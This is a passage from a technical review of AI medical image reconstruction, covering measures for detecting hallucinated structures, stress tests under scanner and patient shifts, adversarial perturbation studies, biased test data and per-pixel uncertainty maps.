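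The method's error rates are unknown. Kc and colleagues reviewed the flagged MRI patches with a medical officer and found some anomaly in nearly all of them, but people find a difference more easily when they know a patch has been flagged. Nobody has systematically searched the unflagged patches. For CT, the five tuning images came from the same patient as the test images, so the method may do worse on other patients.

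The method misses some errors. It did not flag several false structures on one CT slice and flagged them only three and five slices further on. With slices 3 mm thick, it has several chances to catch an error in a loop of bowel, but a 4 mm metastasis may appear in only one or two slices.

Whether sFRC flags anything can depend on the cut-off. Kc and colleagues also tested PAIL, an advanced method that reconstructs CT images from very few X-ray views (36 in this test). At a cut-off of 0.33, sFRC flagged nothing. At 0.50, with smaller patches, it flagged several regions, and the medical officer confirmed errors there, including changes to the bowel and a lost boundary between muscles. Kc and colleagues suggest plotting the flag rate over a range of cut-offs, similar to the curves that show a diagnostic test's performance at different thresholds. This would be more informative than a single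 rate, but they haven't yet checked such a curve against clinical results.

All these tests simulated the poor scan from the full one, so the two images lined up perfectly. But patients move between separate scans. If a patch contains detail in all directions, a shift of about 0.7 mm lowers the correlation at 0.33 cycles per millimetre to 0.5, and sFRC would then flag even a perfect image.

### A single score for a generative model

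Tivnan, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Index*, propose a score for models that can produce different images from the same scan. They simulate 64 noisy measurements of one known image and reconstruct each of them. For comparison, they add noise to the true image until it looks as noisy as the reconstructions. These noisy copies count as free of hallucinations because no network has processed them. The index is the Hellinger distance between the two collections:

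H = √(1 − ∫√(pq))

Here p and q are the probability densities of the reconstructions and the noisy copies. The index is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

For one pixel with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ and a constant error d, the index is √(1 − exp(−d²/8σ²)). An error as large as the noise gives an index of 0.34. If the model's output has half as much noise, the same error gives 0.63. As the noise approaches zero, the index approaches 1 (100%), however small the error is. Tivnan and colleagues accept that a model with supposedly noiseless outputs always scores 100%, and argue that this is correct because all the variation in its outputs comes from the model. But the index can't rank such models, since a trivial error and a false tumour both score 100%.

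They tested the index on electron microscope images of brain cells, which they restored with a diffusion model. More denoising steps lowered the mean squared error but raised the index, so the index could help a developer decide how many steps to use with a particular model. To make the calculation manageable, they assume that errors are normally distributed and behave the same way everywhere in the image, which describes a single false lesion poorly. The index also doesn't show where in the image the fabricated structure is. When Kc and colleagues calculated a Hellinger distance for their MRI images, the U-Net scored slightly better than the full scan.

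An earlier version of Xia and colleagues' paper, *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging (the DREAM report)* (2025), adapts the index to PET. It matches the noise of the two images in a 3 cm sphere, for instance in the liver, and calculates the index separately for smaller regions. In its example, a diffusion model produced clearer anatomy than a U-Net but had a higher index and more false content. Nobody knows yet which values would be unacceptable, and the index gives a false hot spot in the liver the same weight as one in the bowel, where it would matter less.

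### Errors outside a model's usual range

CHEM, the measure that Li and colleagues propose, keeps the location of each error. It converts the output and the reference into wavelet or shearlet coefficients, each of which describes detail of a certain size and direction at one place. It then gives every coefficient an error bar. Using other images with known references, it widens the bars until they contain 99% of the true values. The score for a coefficient is

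min{max(|output − truth| − bar, 0), 1}

With a threshold of 0.3, a coefficient error of 0.2 scores 0 and an error of 0.5 scores 0.2, the amount above the threshold. Structured errors stand out because a few coefficients can describe them. If an error of total size 1 (the square root of the summed squares) is spread evenly over 4 coefficients, each is off by 0.5, which is above the threshold. If the same error is spread over 400 coefficients, each is off by only 0.05 and scores 0.

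Li and colleagues tested CHEM on galaxies and photographs, leaving medical scans to future work. On photographs enlarged fourfold, a diffusion model had the lowest mean squared error but more regions with high CHEM scores than bicubic interpolation. In Kc and colleagues' tests on smooth images, interpolation received about ten times as many sFRC flags as a GAN. The two studies used different images and networks, but their measures also treat interpolation errors differently. Interpolation loses detail in a predictable way, so its errors mostly stay within CHEM's error bars, whereas sFRC counts them in full.

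This helps if the aim is to exclude plain blur, but each model gets its own error bars, and a model that often makes large errors gets wide ones. The same false detail can then get a lower score in a bad model than in a good one, so developers should also compare the raw errors.

### Planting errors on purpose

Testing any of these measures requires images in which the location of false structure is known, and experts don't agree well enough to provide them. Two experts marked false patches in 50 images for *HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025), and their agreement was only 0.30 on Cohen's kappa. At that level of agreement, if each expert had marked a tenth of the patches, the second would have marked only 37% of those the first marked.

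Kim and colleagues therefore planted the errors themselves. They degraded 1,450 brain MRI slices from healthy adults to resemble scans from a low-field scanner, and restored them with a diffusion model. They then made two altered versions of each restored image, with errors in one to three small patches. In one version, they steered the model away from the measurements in those patches. In the other, they steered it away from the true image but kept it consistent with the measurements. The full set has 4,350 images. Two experts shown a mix of altered and unaltered images told them apart 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing.

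The usual scores work poorly on this set. Kim and colleagues report the AUC, the probability that a random image with a planted error gets a worse score than a random image without one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For errors that fit the measurements, the AUC was 0.51 for PSNR and 0.40 for SSIM.

Their own measure, SHAFE, reached 0.72 to 0.75. It compares patches by the features that a trained vision network extracts, and gives the worst patches far more weight than the rest. If 255 patches differ from the reference by 0.05 and one differs by 0.15, the plain average is 0.0504, but SHAFE's weighting gives 0.149. On 300 real outputs labelled by hand, the best version of SHAFE had an AUC of 0.79, against 0.58 for PSNR.

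Kim and colleagues also used the planted errors to train a detector that takes only the output and the measurements as input, so it needs no reference scan once trained. Its AUC was 0.91 for errors that are inconsistent with the measurements, 0.77 for errors that are consistent with them, and 0.73 on the 300 real outputs.

The 0.77 is surprisingly high, because the measurements in these cases contain no information the detector can use. It may be responding to unusual anatomy in the planted patches, or to subtle traces of the planting that a real error wouldn't have. All the images come from healthy adults, so the results don't show whether such a detector could tell a false lesion from a real one.

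### Testing whether lesions survive

Lesion-detection tasks come closer to the clinical question. Researchers can insert a known lesion into the raw data of some scans, reconstruct all of them, and test whether an observer can tell which images contain it. In a forced-choice test, a person sees two or more images and picks the one with the lesion.

A model observer is a program that does the same job. The simplest kind multiplies the image by a template of the lesion and adds up the result. A Hotelling observer adjusts the template for noise and background, and the channelised version first reduces the image to a few frequency bands. For each of these, the detectability is

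d′ = (average score with lesion − average score without) / standard deviation of the scores

If the scores are normally distributed, a d′ of 2 corresponds to choosing correctly between two images 92% of the time, and a d′ of 1 to 76%. A program can score thousands of images, so a developer can use it to find the acceleration factor at which a 4 mm lesion starts to disappear.

Kc and colleagues object that such a test covers only the lesion it was designed for, whereas fabricated structure is unpredictable. A program that examines one place can detect that the network has erased a lesion there, but not that it has invented one elsewhere. Searching the whole organ partly solves this problem. In the prostate MRI study, the extra false alarms appeared only because the software searched the entire gland.

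A high overlap score can hide a small false lesion. In one approach from the DREAM report, experts or software outline lesions on both the output and the reference, and the Dice coefficient measures the overlap. It is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. If the output reproduces the reference's 300 pixels of lesions exactly but adds a false lesion of 10 pixels, the Dice coefficient is still 600/610, or 0.98, which looks excellent. Counting false and missing lesions separately avoids this problem.

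### Having readers mark the errors

Human readers can notice errors that nobody planned for. *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging (the DREAM report)* describes a five-point scale for rating hallucinations, from 5 for none detectable to 1 for severe ones that make the image unsuitable for clinical use. Averaging these scores can hide rare but severe hallucinations. If 99 images score 5 and one scores 1, the average is 4.96.

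Xia and colleagues recommend that readers also draw a box around each suspected error and describe it briefly, for example as a small false hot spot at the top of the liver. This takes much less time than outlining the error exactly, and other readers can check the result. Readers usually need the reference image to do this, because a realistic error can mislead even an expert.

Showing the output twice would be better still. Readers could first diagnose from it alone, as they would in a clinic, and then mark the errors with the reference beside it. Comparing the two readings would show which errors misled them and which they missed. Readers should also mark structures that appear in the reference but not in the output, although Xia and colleagues' narrow definition doesn't cover these omissions.

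Several readers should assess the same patients in both versions, a design called a multireader multicase study. The analysis can then separate differences between images from differences between readers. Agreement was low in Kim and colleagues' study, which suggests that the differences between readers may be large. Readers looking for differences will find some in any pair of images, so the study also needs control pairs, such as two full scans of the same patient. Xia and colleagues leave open how many cases are enough.

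### Choosing a method

Since every method has gaps, a developer with reference scans could combine them in this order:

1. Decide which error would change treatment. For a patient with suspected brain metastases, it might be the loss of a single 4 mm lesion.
2. Check how well the scans line up. If they are off by more than a fraction of a millimetre and software can't correct this, skip sFRC and similar measures and go straight to readers and lesion detection.
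3. Run sFRC on all test images at several cut-offs, after tuning it on other patients. Include a conventional reconstruction of the same reduced data, to show how many flags come from ordinary loss of detail. SHAFE could be used as a second check, since it measures differences in another way.
4. Give readers the flagged patches mixed with a random sample of unflagged ones, without saying which are which. Suppose they confirm 70% of 787 flags, or 551 errors, and find errors in 2 of 200 unflagged patches. That 1% corresponds to about 112 errors among the other 11,245 patches, so sFRC would have found 83% of the total. But with only 200 patches, the true share could lie between 0.1% and 3.6%, and sFRC may have found anywhere from 58% to 98%. A larger sample is worth the readers' time.
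5. Test the lesion from step 1 directly. Use a model observer to narrow down the scan settings, then have readers search complete images from patients with and without such lesions. If sFRC shows few flags but readers lose the lesion, rely on the readers.
6. Use the hallucination index only to choose how strongly a particular generative model should denoise, and CHEM only as an experimental map of where to look. A detector trained on planted errors needs a test on real lesions before anyone relies on it for patients without a reference scan.

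## Testing a model on patients and scanners unlike its training data

Developers usually test a reconstruction network on scans much like those in its training data. Heckel and colleagues warn that such tests can't reliably predict how the network will perform elsewhere. The hospital that buys it may use another make of scanner, or treat children when the training images came from adults. These differences are called distribution shift. In two earlier examples, a network trained on adult brains no longer outperformed classical methods on children's scans, and sFRC raised more flags on a CT network's output when the images were sharper than those it had learned from. A stress test checks for such drops in performance before the network is used in patient care.

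### Which changes to test

| Change | Effect on what the network has learned | How failure may show |
|---|---|---|
| Age group | Anatomy and contrast differ; young infants even have reversed contrast between grey and white matter | Tissue borders in the wrong place |
| Rare disease | The training images contain few or no examples | Normal-looking tissue in place of a lesion |
| Scanner vendor | Contrast, noise and built-in filters differ | False texture, leftover aliasing |
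| Field strength | Weaker magnets give noisier data and different contrast | Noise turned into fine structure, or faint lesions smoothed away |
| Coil | The number of coils and the regions they detect change the forward model | Aliasing, uneven brightness |
| Reconstruction kernel (the CT filter) | Texture is sharper or smoother than in training | False spots, distorted small structures |
| Sampling pattern | The gaps in k-space cause artefacts the network has not learned to remove | Ghosts that resemble anatomy |
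| Acceleration factor | The network expects a certain amount of missing data | Lost lesions at higher factors, needless "corrections" at lower ones |
| Motion | The forward model no longer describes the scan | Blur or ghosts, which the network may sharpen into false edges |

Rare disease is the hardest of these to test because few hospitals have enough cases. *Assessment of resolution and noise in magnetic resonance images* explains that a network can suppress disease missing from its training set or replace it with realistic output. Its U-Net images looked sharp and free of aliasing but contained false structures, even though the data weren't chosen to provoke them. GRAPPA, an older method that uses several coils to fill gaps in k-space, left more noise but did not blur or alter the anatomy. The tumours that CycleGAN added and removed show that a change in disease prevalence also counts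 as a shift.

Radiologists can doubt images from a scanner the model wasn't trained on as much as images from a much faster scan. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* reports that some radiologists doubted that images from scans accelerated eightfold were fit for clinical use. They had the same doubt about images from scans accelerated fourfold on scanners absent from the training data.

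Developers can simulate some differences from the training data. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025), which tests a detector of unfamiliar brain images, simulates head movement with random rotations of up to 10° and shifts of up to 10 mm. Its 21 test sets also include ghosting, CT scans in place of MRI, and scans of the abdomen and spine. Differences between scanner vendors are harder to simulate because manufacturers don't publish all their processing, so testing for them requires real scans.

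Good average results for motion correction may not carry over to other patients and scanners. *Deep Learning for Brain MRI Artifact Correction* reports an average SSIM of 0.92, but it excluded studies of children and of scanners below 1.5 tesla. Children often move, and low-field scans are noisier.

### Telling an unfamiliar scan from a difficult one

A network's score can change on new data because the new images are easier or harder to reconstruct, so the change alone doesn't show how well the network copes. *Open World MRI Reconstruction with Bias-Calibrated Adaptation* (2026) gives scores for knees and brains at eightfold acceleration. Filling the missing k-space samples with zeros scored 19.8 dB on knees and 23.7 dB on brains, and total variation scored 26.0 and 28.1 dB. Neither method learns from training images, so the brain images must be easier by this measure. A 1 dB gain on brains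 therefore wouldn't show that a network trained on knees is robust, since total variation gained 2.1 dB.

A stress test needs a classical method run on the same data for comparison. A second copy of the network, trained on the new kind of scan, is a better comparison. If the original network scores 30 dB on the new scans and the retrained copy scores 33 dB, the 3 dB gap is due to unfamiliarity, and any other change from the original's score on familiar scans is due to the images themselves.

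It helps to change one factor at a time, starting from full raw scans, and then combine changes that occur together in practice, such as a restless child in an older scanner. Each group needs its own lesions. At 60 per group, as in the brain metastasis example, the nine changes in the table would require 540, so a developer with fewer should start with the changes that will occur at the hospital.

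### Six networks and three ways to fail

In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019, final version 2020), Antun, Renna and colleagues tested four networks for MRI and two for CT. The paper started a long argument about whether learned reconstruction is less robust than the methods it replaces.

In one test, a computer searched for a tiny change to the image or measurements that would damage the output as much as possible (an adversarial perturbation). Three MRI networks (Deep MRI, AUTOMAP and MRI-VN) produced severe errors, and a CT network, Med 50, was moderately unstable. With Deep MRI, a change too small to see produced an error that a doctor would find hard to recognise as false.

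Researchers also added playing-card symbols and letters to the images to stand in for a small tumour. Ell 50, a CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses, lost all of them. DAGAN, an MRI network, blurred them badly, and MRI-VN did somewhat better. Deep MRI reproduced them well, even though its training data contained no such shapes and it received 25% of the k-space data instead of the 33% it was trained for. A network that failed one test could therefore pass another.

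The third test gave the networks more measurements than they had been trained on, which ought to improve their images. AUTOMAP can't accept a different number of measurements. Of the other five, Ell 50, Med 50 and DAGAN produced worse images, MRI-VN stopped improving, and Deep MRI improved. A technician who chooses a slower scan to get a better image could therefore get a worse one. Physics World's *AI-reconstructed medical images can’t be trusted* (2020) reports that the team wanted regulators to approve such networks only after thorough testing.

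Antun and colleagues tailored the tiny changes to each network and then tested a classical method on the same changes. The classical method performed well, but they did not look for the changes that would harm it most, which weakens the comparison.

### The same test for classical methods

In *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) trained more than 25 networks and compared them with total variation, tailoring the noise to each method. In every setting they tried, including knee MRI, they found networks that were at least as robust as total variation. The networks also did better than total variation with moderate or strong random noise.

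Under strong tailored noise, though, the errors looked different. Total variation smeared the knee image like an oil painting. The network's image stayed sharp and the joint was largely unaffected, but tiny vessels appeared in the surrounding fat. Genzel and colleagues measured the total squared error, which can't distinguish between these failures. A radiologist would notice the smearing but might think the vessels were real.

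In a related test with simulated ellipses, a network's reconstruction showed false ellipses at a noise level of 8%. Total variation reconstruction of the same altered measurements showed them too. The noise had put the false ellipses into the data, so the network was not their only cause.

Training a network without noise can make it unstable. In a test on handwritten digits, the error of a network trained this way rose sharply once noise tailored to disrupt it reached about 15% of the signal, while a copy trained with random noise stayed stable. Developers can easily make this mistake with real scans, because when they delete part of a full scan to create a training example, the remaining readings match the reference image exactly, including its noise. Adding fresh noise during training is an easy remedy for the instability, but it doesn't help when the same readings could have come from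 two different patients.

### What happened under ordinary shifts

In *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) compared four methods of reconstructing fourfold-accelerated, multi-coil MRI scans: a U-Net, the more advanced VarNet, a classical wavelet-based method, and ConvDecoder, a network fitted to each scan without training images. On ten knee images, every method was vulnerable to noise tailored to it. Noise tailored to the U-Net had little effect on the wavelet method, and vice versa.

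They then tested three kinds of shift:

- From the fastMRI knee scans to 18 knee scans from Stanford, with slices 0.6 mm thick instead of 3 mm.
- From knees to brains and from brains to knees, with 100 test images of each.
- From ordinary knee images to the 100 hardest of 995, which they chose with a fifth method so as not to favour any of the four.

All the methods lost a similar amount of SSIM under each shift, so the method that scored best before a shift usually still scored best after it. The classical method has only a few settings to tune and no learned anatomy, so its similar loss suggests that much of the drop came from harder images, such as thinner slices, which give a weaker signal.

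Two details make the result less reassuring. The Stanford scans had a different k-space resolution, which caused problems for VarNet in particular, and Darestani and colleagues adjusted the data by hand before the comparison, which a hospital might not know to do. Some brain images from the networks trained on knees also contained aliasing that the networks had not removed.

Darestani and colleagues tested the recovery of small details on 22 knee images with marked abnormalities, measuring the error only inside the marked regions. VarNet did best, followed by the U-Net, ConvDecoder and the wavelet method, the same order as for overall image quality. This is useful evidence against the idea that networks gain their high scores by sacrificing small details. But 22 images are too few to rule out rare losses, and a method with a lower average error can still miss individual lesions. Darestani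 and colleagues cite a knee from an earlier fastMRI challenge in which every competing network missed a small meniscal tear that might have needed surgery.

Classical methods are not always as fragile as learned ones. *Robustness and Exploration of Variational and Machine Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems* (2024) points out that many classical methods have mathematical guarantees that a small change in the measurements can cause only a small change in the output, where the output change is measured by data consistency and by a distance based on the method's own penalty. This stability is an advantage, but even a perfectly stable method can erase a lesion from the image.

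### Whether such noise occurs in practice

*The current status of AI-accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* (Haller et al., 2025), an overview by seven radiologists, calls tailored noise "vanishingly unlikely" in real life. A rough calculation supports this for random noise. The knee experiment by Genzel and colleagues used 17,178 complex readings, or 34,356 separate numbers. Random noise spreads over all of them, so only about 1/√34,356, or 1/185, of its strength typically falls on any one pattern. It would have to be roughly 185 times as strong as noise concentrated in the worst pattern to do the same damage. If many patterns are harmful, weaker random noise could do that damage, but it would still be a very inefficient way to cause it.

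Gottschling and colleagues object that the harmful changes are not isolated points. Their theorem covers every change within a small region around a harmful one, so random noise has a nonzero chance of landing there, though that chance could be far too small to matter. Their stronger argument is that real disturbances are not purely random. Slight patient movement or a faulty coil corrupts the data in a specific way. Studying random noise can't show how often such disturbances are harmful, so motion and hardware faults need their own stress test.

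*Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday, Saeys and Peck, February 2026) reports that a U-Net and VarNet produced false structures in brain and knee scans after the scan data were changed in ways that were practically invisible in a simple reconstruction. The false structures included brain folds that did not exist and knee joints with an altered shape. Simple reconstructions of the changed and unchanged data agreed closely, with an average PSNR of 50 to 62 dB depending on the dataset. For the networks' reconstructions, the PSNR fell to between 26 and 42 dB.

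A hospital has no unaltered copy of a scan to compare with, so Buğday and colleagues also tried a check that a hospital could run. They reconstructed each scan with total variation and compared that image with the network's. Three standard scores (PSNR, SSIM and normalised root mean squared error) had almost the same distributions whether or not the scan had been altered, so they could not reliably reveal the errors.

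The study concludes that noise alone could easily cause such errors, but its experiments don't establish this, because the researchers chose the changes to provoke errors. The researchers also identified the false structures themselves, without a panel of radiologists. The results are best read as a warning about the scores and about what these networks can produce, but they don't measure how often such errors occur.

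Heckel and colleagues find no conclusive evidence that learned methods are more sensitive than classical ones to worst-case changes. That seems right about the size of the errors, but for fabricated structure the kind of error matters more. The sharp false vessels in the knee are harder to detect than visible smearing.

### Test data that flatter the model

The way data are prepared can also bias a stress test. Raw k-space data are scarce, so researchers often download finished images and simulate measurements from them. Shimron and colleagues named the resulting bias an "implicit data crime" in 2022. In their 2021 preprint, *Subtle Data Crimes*, they processed raw MRI data in the ways that public databases commonly do and showed that compressed sensing, dictionary learning (which builds images from a learned set of small patterns) and neural networks all then looked better than they were.

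One cause is that many scanners zero-pad the measured k-space, surrounding it with zeros to produce a larger, smoother-looking image. Suppose that only the central 160 of 320 lines were measured, and that a researcher simulates fourfold acceleration by keeping 80 lines, 26 in the centre and 54 spread evenly over the rest. About 25 of those 54 fall within the measured region, so the simulated scan keeps about 51 of the 160 measured lines. The true acceleration factor is therefore about 3.1, because the skipped lines outside that region contained only zeros.

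JPEG compression has a similar effect, because it discards fine detail that the network would otherwise have to restore. PSNR and SSIM can't reveal either problem, since the reference image has been through the same processing. A network trained on such data may also remove clinically important details from real scans.

A researcher can reverse zero-padding by cropping the padded k-space data to their original size, if those data are available. JPEG compression and the merging of several coils into one image cannot be reversed, so the only sound remedy is to use raw data. This affects some of the evidence above. Genzel and colleagues calculated their knee measurements from finished images that combined several coils, and the Dutch prostate study also started from finished images. Their comparisons between methods may still hold, but all the methods could perform worse on real scans.

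### Broader training and adaptation

The simplest defence is to train on more kinds of scan. Lin and Heckel (2023), in *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, combined data from different scanners and body parts. The resulting networks performed at least as well on unfamiliar data as a network trained on the best single source, without performing worse on familiar data. A vendor therefore has little reason to keep the training set narrow. But the best single source may still be a poor match for the new scanner, so a hospital can't infer from this result how much of the lost performance broader training would recover.

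Measuring how much of the loss on unfamiliar data an improvement recovers requires the retrained copy from the stress test. If the original network scores 30 dB, the retrained copy 33 dB and an improved version 32 dB, the improvement has recovered two thirds of the loss. The method in *Open World MRI Reconstruction with Bias-Calibrated Adaptation* adapts to each new scan and came first in 10 of 12 comparisons across sampling patterns and acceleration factors, and second in the other two. That is a strong result against its competitors, but rankings can't show how much of the loss a method recovers, because even the top-ranked method may recover only a small part of it.

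Heckel and colleagues describe two other forms of adaptation. A hospital with a few full scans from its own machine can continue the network's training on them. A hospital without full scans can adjust the network to the scan being reconstructed, which is known as test-time training. This adjustment can correct errors in the part the scanner measured, but because the scan is incomplete, it provides no direct evidence about the null space.

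*Unsupervised Detection of Distribution Shift in Inverse Problems using Diffusion Models* (2025) uses undersampled scans to measure distribution shift. It compares a model trained on brains with others trained on knees or prostates using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Adapting the prostate model with 64 undersampled measurements brought it closer to the brain model. A smaller divergence is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether lesions are preserved, because a model can match typical brains well and still erase unusual anatomy.

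### Detecting unfamiliar scans automatically

If a network can't handle a scan, software could warn the staff. The warning doesn't restore the lost quality, but it lets them repeat the scan at a lower speed. The network's own uncertainty estimate may be unreliable on these particular scans, so researchers have developed separate detectors.

*Bayesian model selection and misspecification testing in imaging inverse problems* (2025) scores how well a trained diffusion model fits a new set of measurements. With a model trained on brains, the score separated 50 brain scans from 50 knee scans very well at both fourfold and eightfold acceleration. A small lesion in an otherwise ordinary brain is much harder to detect than the difference between a knee and a brain. The alarm threshold was the 95th percentile of scores from 50 scans similar to the training data, so about 5% of such scans should trigger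 a false alarm. If one patient in 1,000 has a type of lesion absent from the training data, even a detector that catches every such lesion would raise about 50 false alarms for each lesion it finds.

*KLIP* (2026) is designed to detect these small changes. While a diffusion model reconstructs the image, the method measures, block by block, how far the scan data shift the result from what the model would generate without them. It needs no examples of unfamiliar images, and it detected subtle, local features that were absent from the training data. A warning about a specific location is also more useful to a radiologist than a score for the whole scan.

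*Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors* (2025) proposes reconstructing the image several times from random subsets of the measurements and checking how much the results vary. In an early test with handwritten digits, a model trained on zeros gave more stable results for zeros than for other digits. The paper suggests collecting more measurements until the image stops changing much, which could recover real information as well as flag a problem.

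But according to the paper, the method can miss a shift correlated with the forward model. For example, a lesion in the null space leaves every subset of the measurements unchanged, so the image looks stable and no detector that relies on the scan data alone can flag that patient.

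## Reading a per-pixel uncertainty map

An uncertainty map is an extra image that shows a model's estimate of how wrong the scan may be at each pixel. Software usually displays high uncertainty as bright. With a reliable map, a radiologist could tell which parts of a fast scan to doubt, even without a reference image. But there are several kinds of map, and they measure different things.

### Four ways to make a map

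The most direct way is to train a network to output two images, one with the pixel values x̂ and one with a standard deviation s for each pixel. If the true value is x, training minimises

(x − x̂)² / (2s²) + log s

A larger s reduces the penalty for a large error, but the second term penalizes a large s at every pixel. The best s is therefore the typical size of the network's error on similar pixels. *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (Giannakopoulos, Muthukumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant in which two extra networks estimate an upper and a lower limit for each pixel, and the map shows the distance between them.

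An ensemble is a group of networks, often about five, trained on the same data from different random starting points. Each network reconstructs the scan, and the map shows the standard deviation of their outputs at each pixel.

Dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network. It switches off a random selection of the network's units, normally only during training. If it stays on afterwards, repeated runs on the same scan give slightly different images. *Learning to Predict Error for MRI Reconstruction* (2020) tested this with 50 runs per scan, switching off between 5% and 50% of the units. The error estimates improved as the share of units switched off fell, so the quality of the map depends on a setting unrelated to the patient.

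The fourth way is to draw many images from a diffusion model for the same measurements and calculate their standard deviation at each pixel. According to *High Volume Rate 3D Ultrasound Reconstruction with Diffusion Models* (2025), when a scanner records only some of its scan lines, the images hardly differ on the recorded lines and vary more on the lines the model fills in.

### Uncertain data and uncertain models

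Data (aleatoric) uncertainty comes from noise and missing measurements, and would remain even with a perfect model. Model (epistemic) uncertainty comes from limited or unsuitable training, and more training examples can reduce it. In *Bayesian deep learning for accelerated MR image reconstruction*, Schlemper, Castro and colleagues used a predicted variance to estimate data uncertainty and dropout to estimate model uncertainty.

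In the earlier two-pixel scanner example, one patient in 100 has a lesion, with pixel values of (9, 1) instead of (5, 5). Five perfectly trained networks that minimise squared error will all output (5.04, 4.96). The ensemble map measures only how much the networks disagree, so it is zero even though the scan can't show whether there is a lesion. A predicted variance would do better here, giving a standard deviation of 0.4 for each pixel.

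A map that measures only the effect of noise is even more limited. *Efficient noise calculation in deep learning-based MRI reconstructions* estimates how much random scanner noise changes each pixel of a network's output. If a network always outputs healthy tissue in some location, noise doesn't change those pixels, so the map is dark there whether or not the patient has a lesion.

Sampling should capture all the data uncertainty, but only if the model draws from the posterior, the correct distribution of images for that scan. In practice it draws from an approximation. *Product-of-Gaussian-Mixture Diffusion Models for Joint Nonlinear MRI Reconstruction* (2026) made maps from 100 reconstructions and found more spread at higher acceleration, as expected, but notes that its samples don't come from the true posterior. *Geometry-Aware Diffusion Approximate Posterior Sampling for Sparse-View and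 Limited-Angle CT* (2026) drew 20 images with each of several samplers. Three established samplers gave more spread than the paper's own method in all five scan settings. A small spread can mean that the data leave little doubt about the image or that the sampler has explored too few possibilities, and a large spread can come from an unstable sampler.

The spread of the samples also changes with technical choices. In *Conditional Diffusion Posterior Alignment for Sparse-View CT Reconstruction*, Barba, Kirschner and Béjar (2026) added a penalty on differences between neighbouring slices, a common way to make a 3D image more consistent. The penalty reduced the spread, although the measurements were the same.

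### How well the maps match actual errors

Researchers usually test a map by correlating it with the true error at each pixel, which they can calculate when they have a full scan. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means none.

Giannakopoulos and colleagues tested their maps on fastMRI brain and knee scans. *Trustworthy MRI Reconstruction via Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification with Sparsity Prior Models* (Eldaly, Figini and Alexander, 2026) used 50 brain images to compare ensembles of networks with samples based on classical penalties such as total variation. *When Uncertainty Fails to Localize Error* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated CT scans with only 25 X-ray views.

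| Map | Test | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
| Upper and lower limits (Giannakopoulos and colleagues) | Brain MRI, fourfold, after blurring both maps | 0.91 |
| Upper and lower limits (Giannakopoulos and colleagues) | Brain MRI, without blurring | 0.39 |
| Ensembles (Eldaly and colleagues) | Brain MRI, 5 to 40% of k-space | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| Samples with classical penalties (Eldaly and colleagues) | Brain MRI, 5 to 40% of k-space | 0.70 to 0.75 |
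| Ensemble of five (Zhao and colleagues) | CT of 15 objects, whole volume | 0.85 |
| Ensemble of five (Zhao and colleagues) | CT of 15 objects, inside the object only | 0.20 |
| Diffusion samples (Zhao and colleagues) | CT of eight people, inside the body only | 0.38 |
| Diffusion samples, compared with the error of another method's images (Zhao and colleagues) | CT of eight people, inside the body only | 0.18 |

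The fall from 0.85 to 0.20 is the most important result in the table. Much of a CT volume is air around the object, where error and uncertainty are both low. A map that only separates the object from the air therefore gets a high correlation, but a radiologist needs to know which part of the liver to doubt. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 prostate MRI study by van Lohuizen and colleagues in which the correlation was also much weaker inside the prostate than across the whole slice.

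Background may inflate other figures in the table too, though probably not the 0.91, because Giannakopoulos and colleagues also divided each image into 100 patches and report an average correlation of 0.96 within them. Their result depends more on blurring. They blurred the maps to suppress random noise in single pixels, which is reasonable, but the correlation is much lower without blurring, so their map indicates a doubtful area, not the exact pixels that are wrong.

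Zhao and colleagues also looked for the reason why ensembles do badly inside the object. For any group of reconstructions, at each pixel,

average squared error = (error of their mean)² + variance among them

An ensemble map shows only the variance among the networks' outputs, so it misses the error they share. In the researchers' ensembles of five networks, this shared error, measured as the error of the mean, made up 89% of the squared error inside the object. The map could still be useful if the networks disagreed most where their shared error was largest, but a related map that the researchers tested had a correlation of 0.43 with the disagreement and only 0.10 with the shared error.

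In the comparison by Eldaly and colleagues, uncertainty maps from samples based on classical penalties did two to three times as well as maps from ensembles. Each map was scored against the errors of its own method, so this result doesn't mean that the images were more accurate. A method with large errors can still score well if those errors are predictable. The sampling also took 7 to 9.5 minutes per image, and the comparison used a random k-space pattern that real scanners don't use.

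Averaging a map over the whole image can help identify bad scans. In *NPB-REC* (2024), a study of MRI reconstruction, this average had a correlation of 0.93 with the image's error, or 0.89 when the maps came from dropout. But the dropout average did not rise significantly when networks trained on knee scans received brain scans, so a hospital relying on it would have had no warning of an obvious mismatch.

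For PET, tests that compare per-pixel uncertainty maps with actual errors are hard to find. *Personalized MR-Informed Diffusion Models for 3D PET Image Reconstruction* (2025) found that diffusion methods had lower variance than conventional ones but higher bias, so their results were more consistent but not more accurate. In *Mixed Poisson diffusion models and application to posterior sampling* (2026), a standard diffusion method matched or beat the paper's own methods on several image scores but made larger errors in lesions. The paper notes that the usual scores don't measure the spread of the samples.

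### Whether the maps flag fabricated structure

A high correlation provides little evidence about small lesions. The false lesion in the PSNR example covered 36 of 102,400 pixels, so a map could miss it with almost no effect on the correlation. Most of the direct evidence comes from individual examples.

Some published examples are encouraging. In *QUTCC* (2025), two methods added to an MRI scan a feature that was absent from the full scan, and both of their maps were bright at that spot. Giannakopoulos and colleagues show three abnormal brains in which their map is bright over the lesions or the edge of a treated area. The map also became much brighter around an artificial lesion they added to a scan. It correctly stayed dark over a torn meniscus that the network had reconstructed well.

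In the same study, the researchers trained another network for comparison, to predict the size of the error directly. In one patient, its map was dark, wrongly indicating a small error, over the part of a lesion where the error was large.

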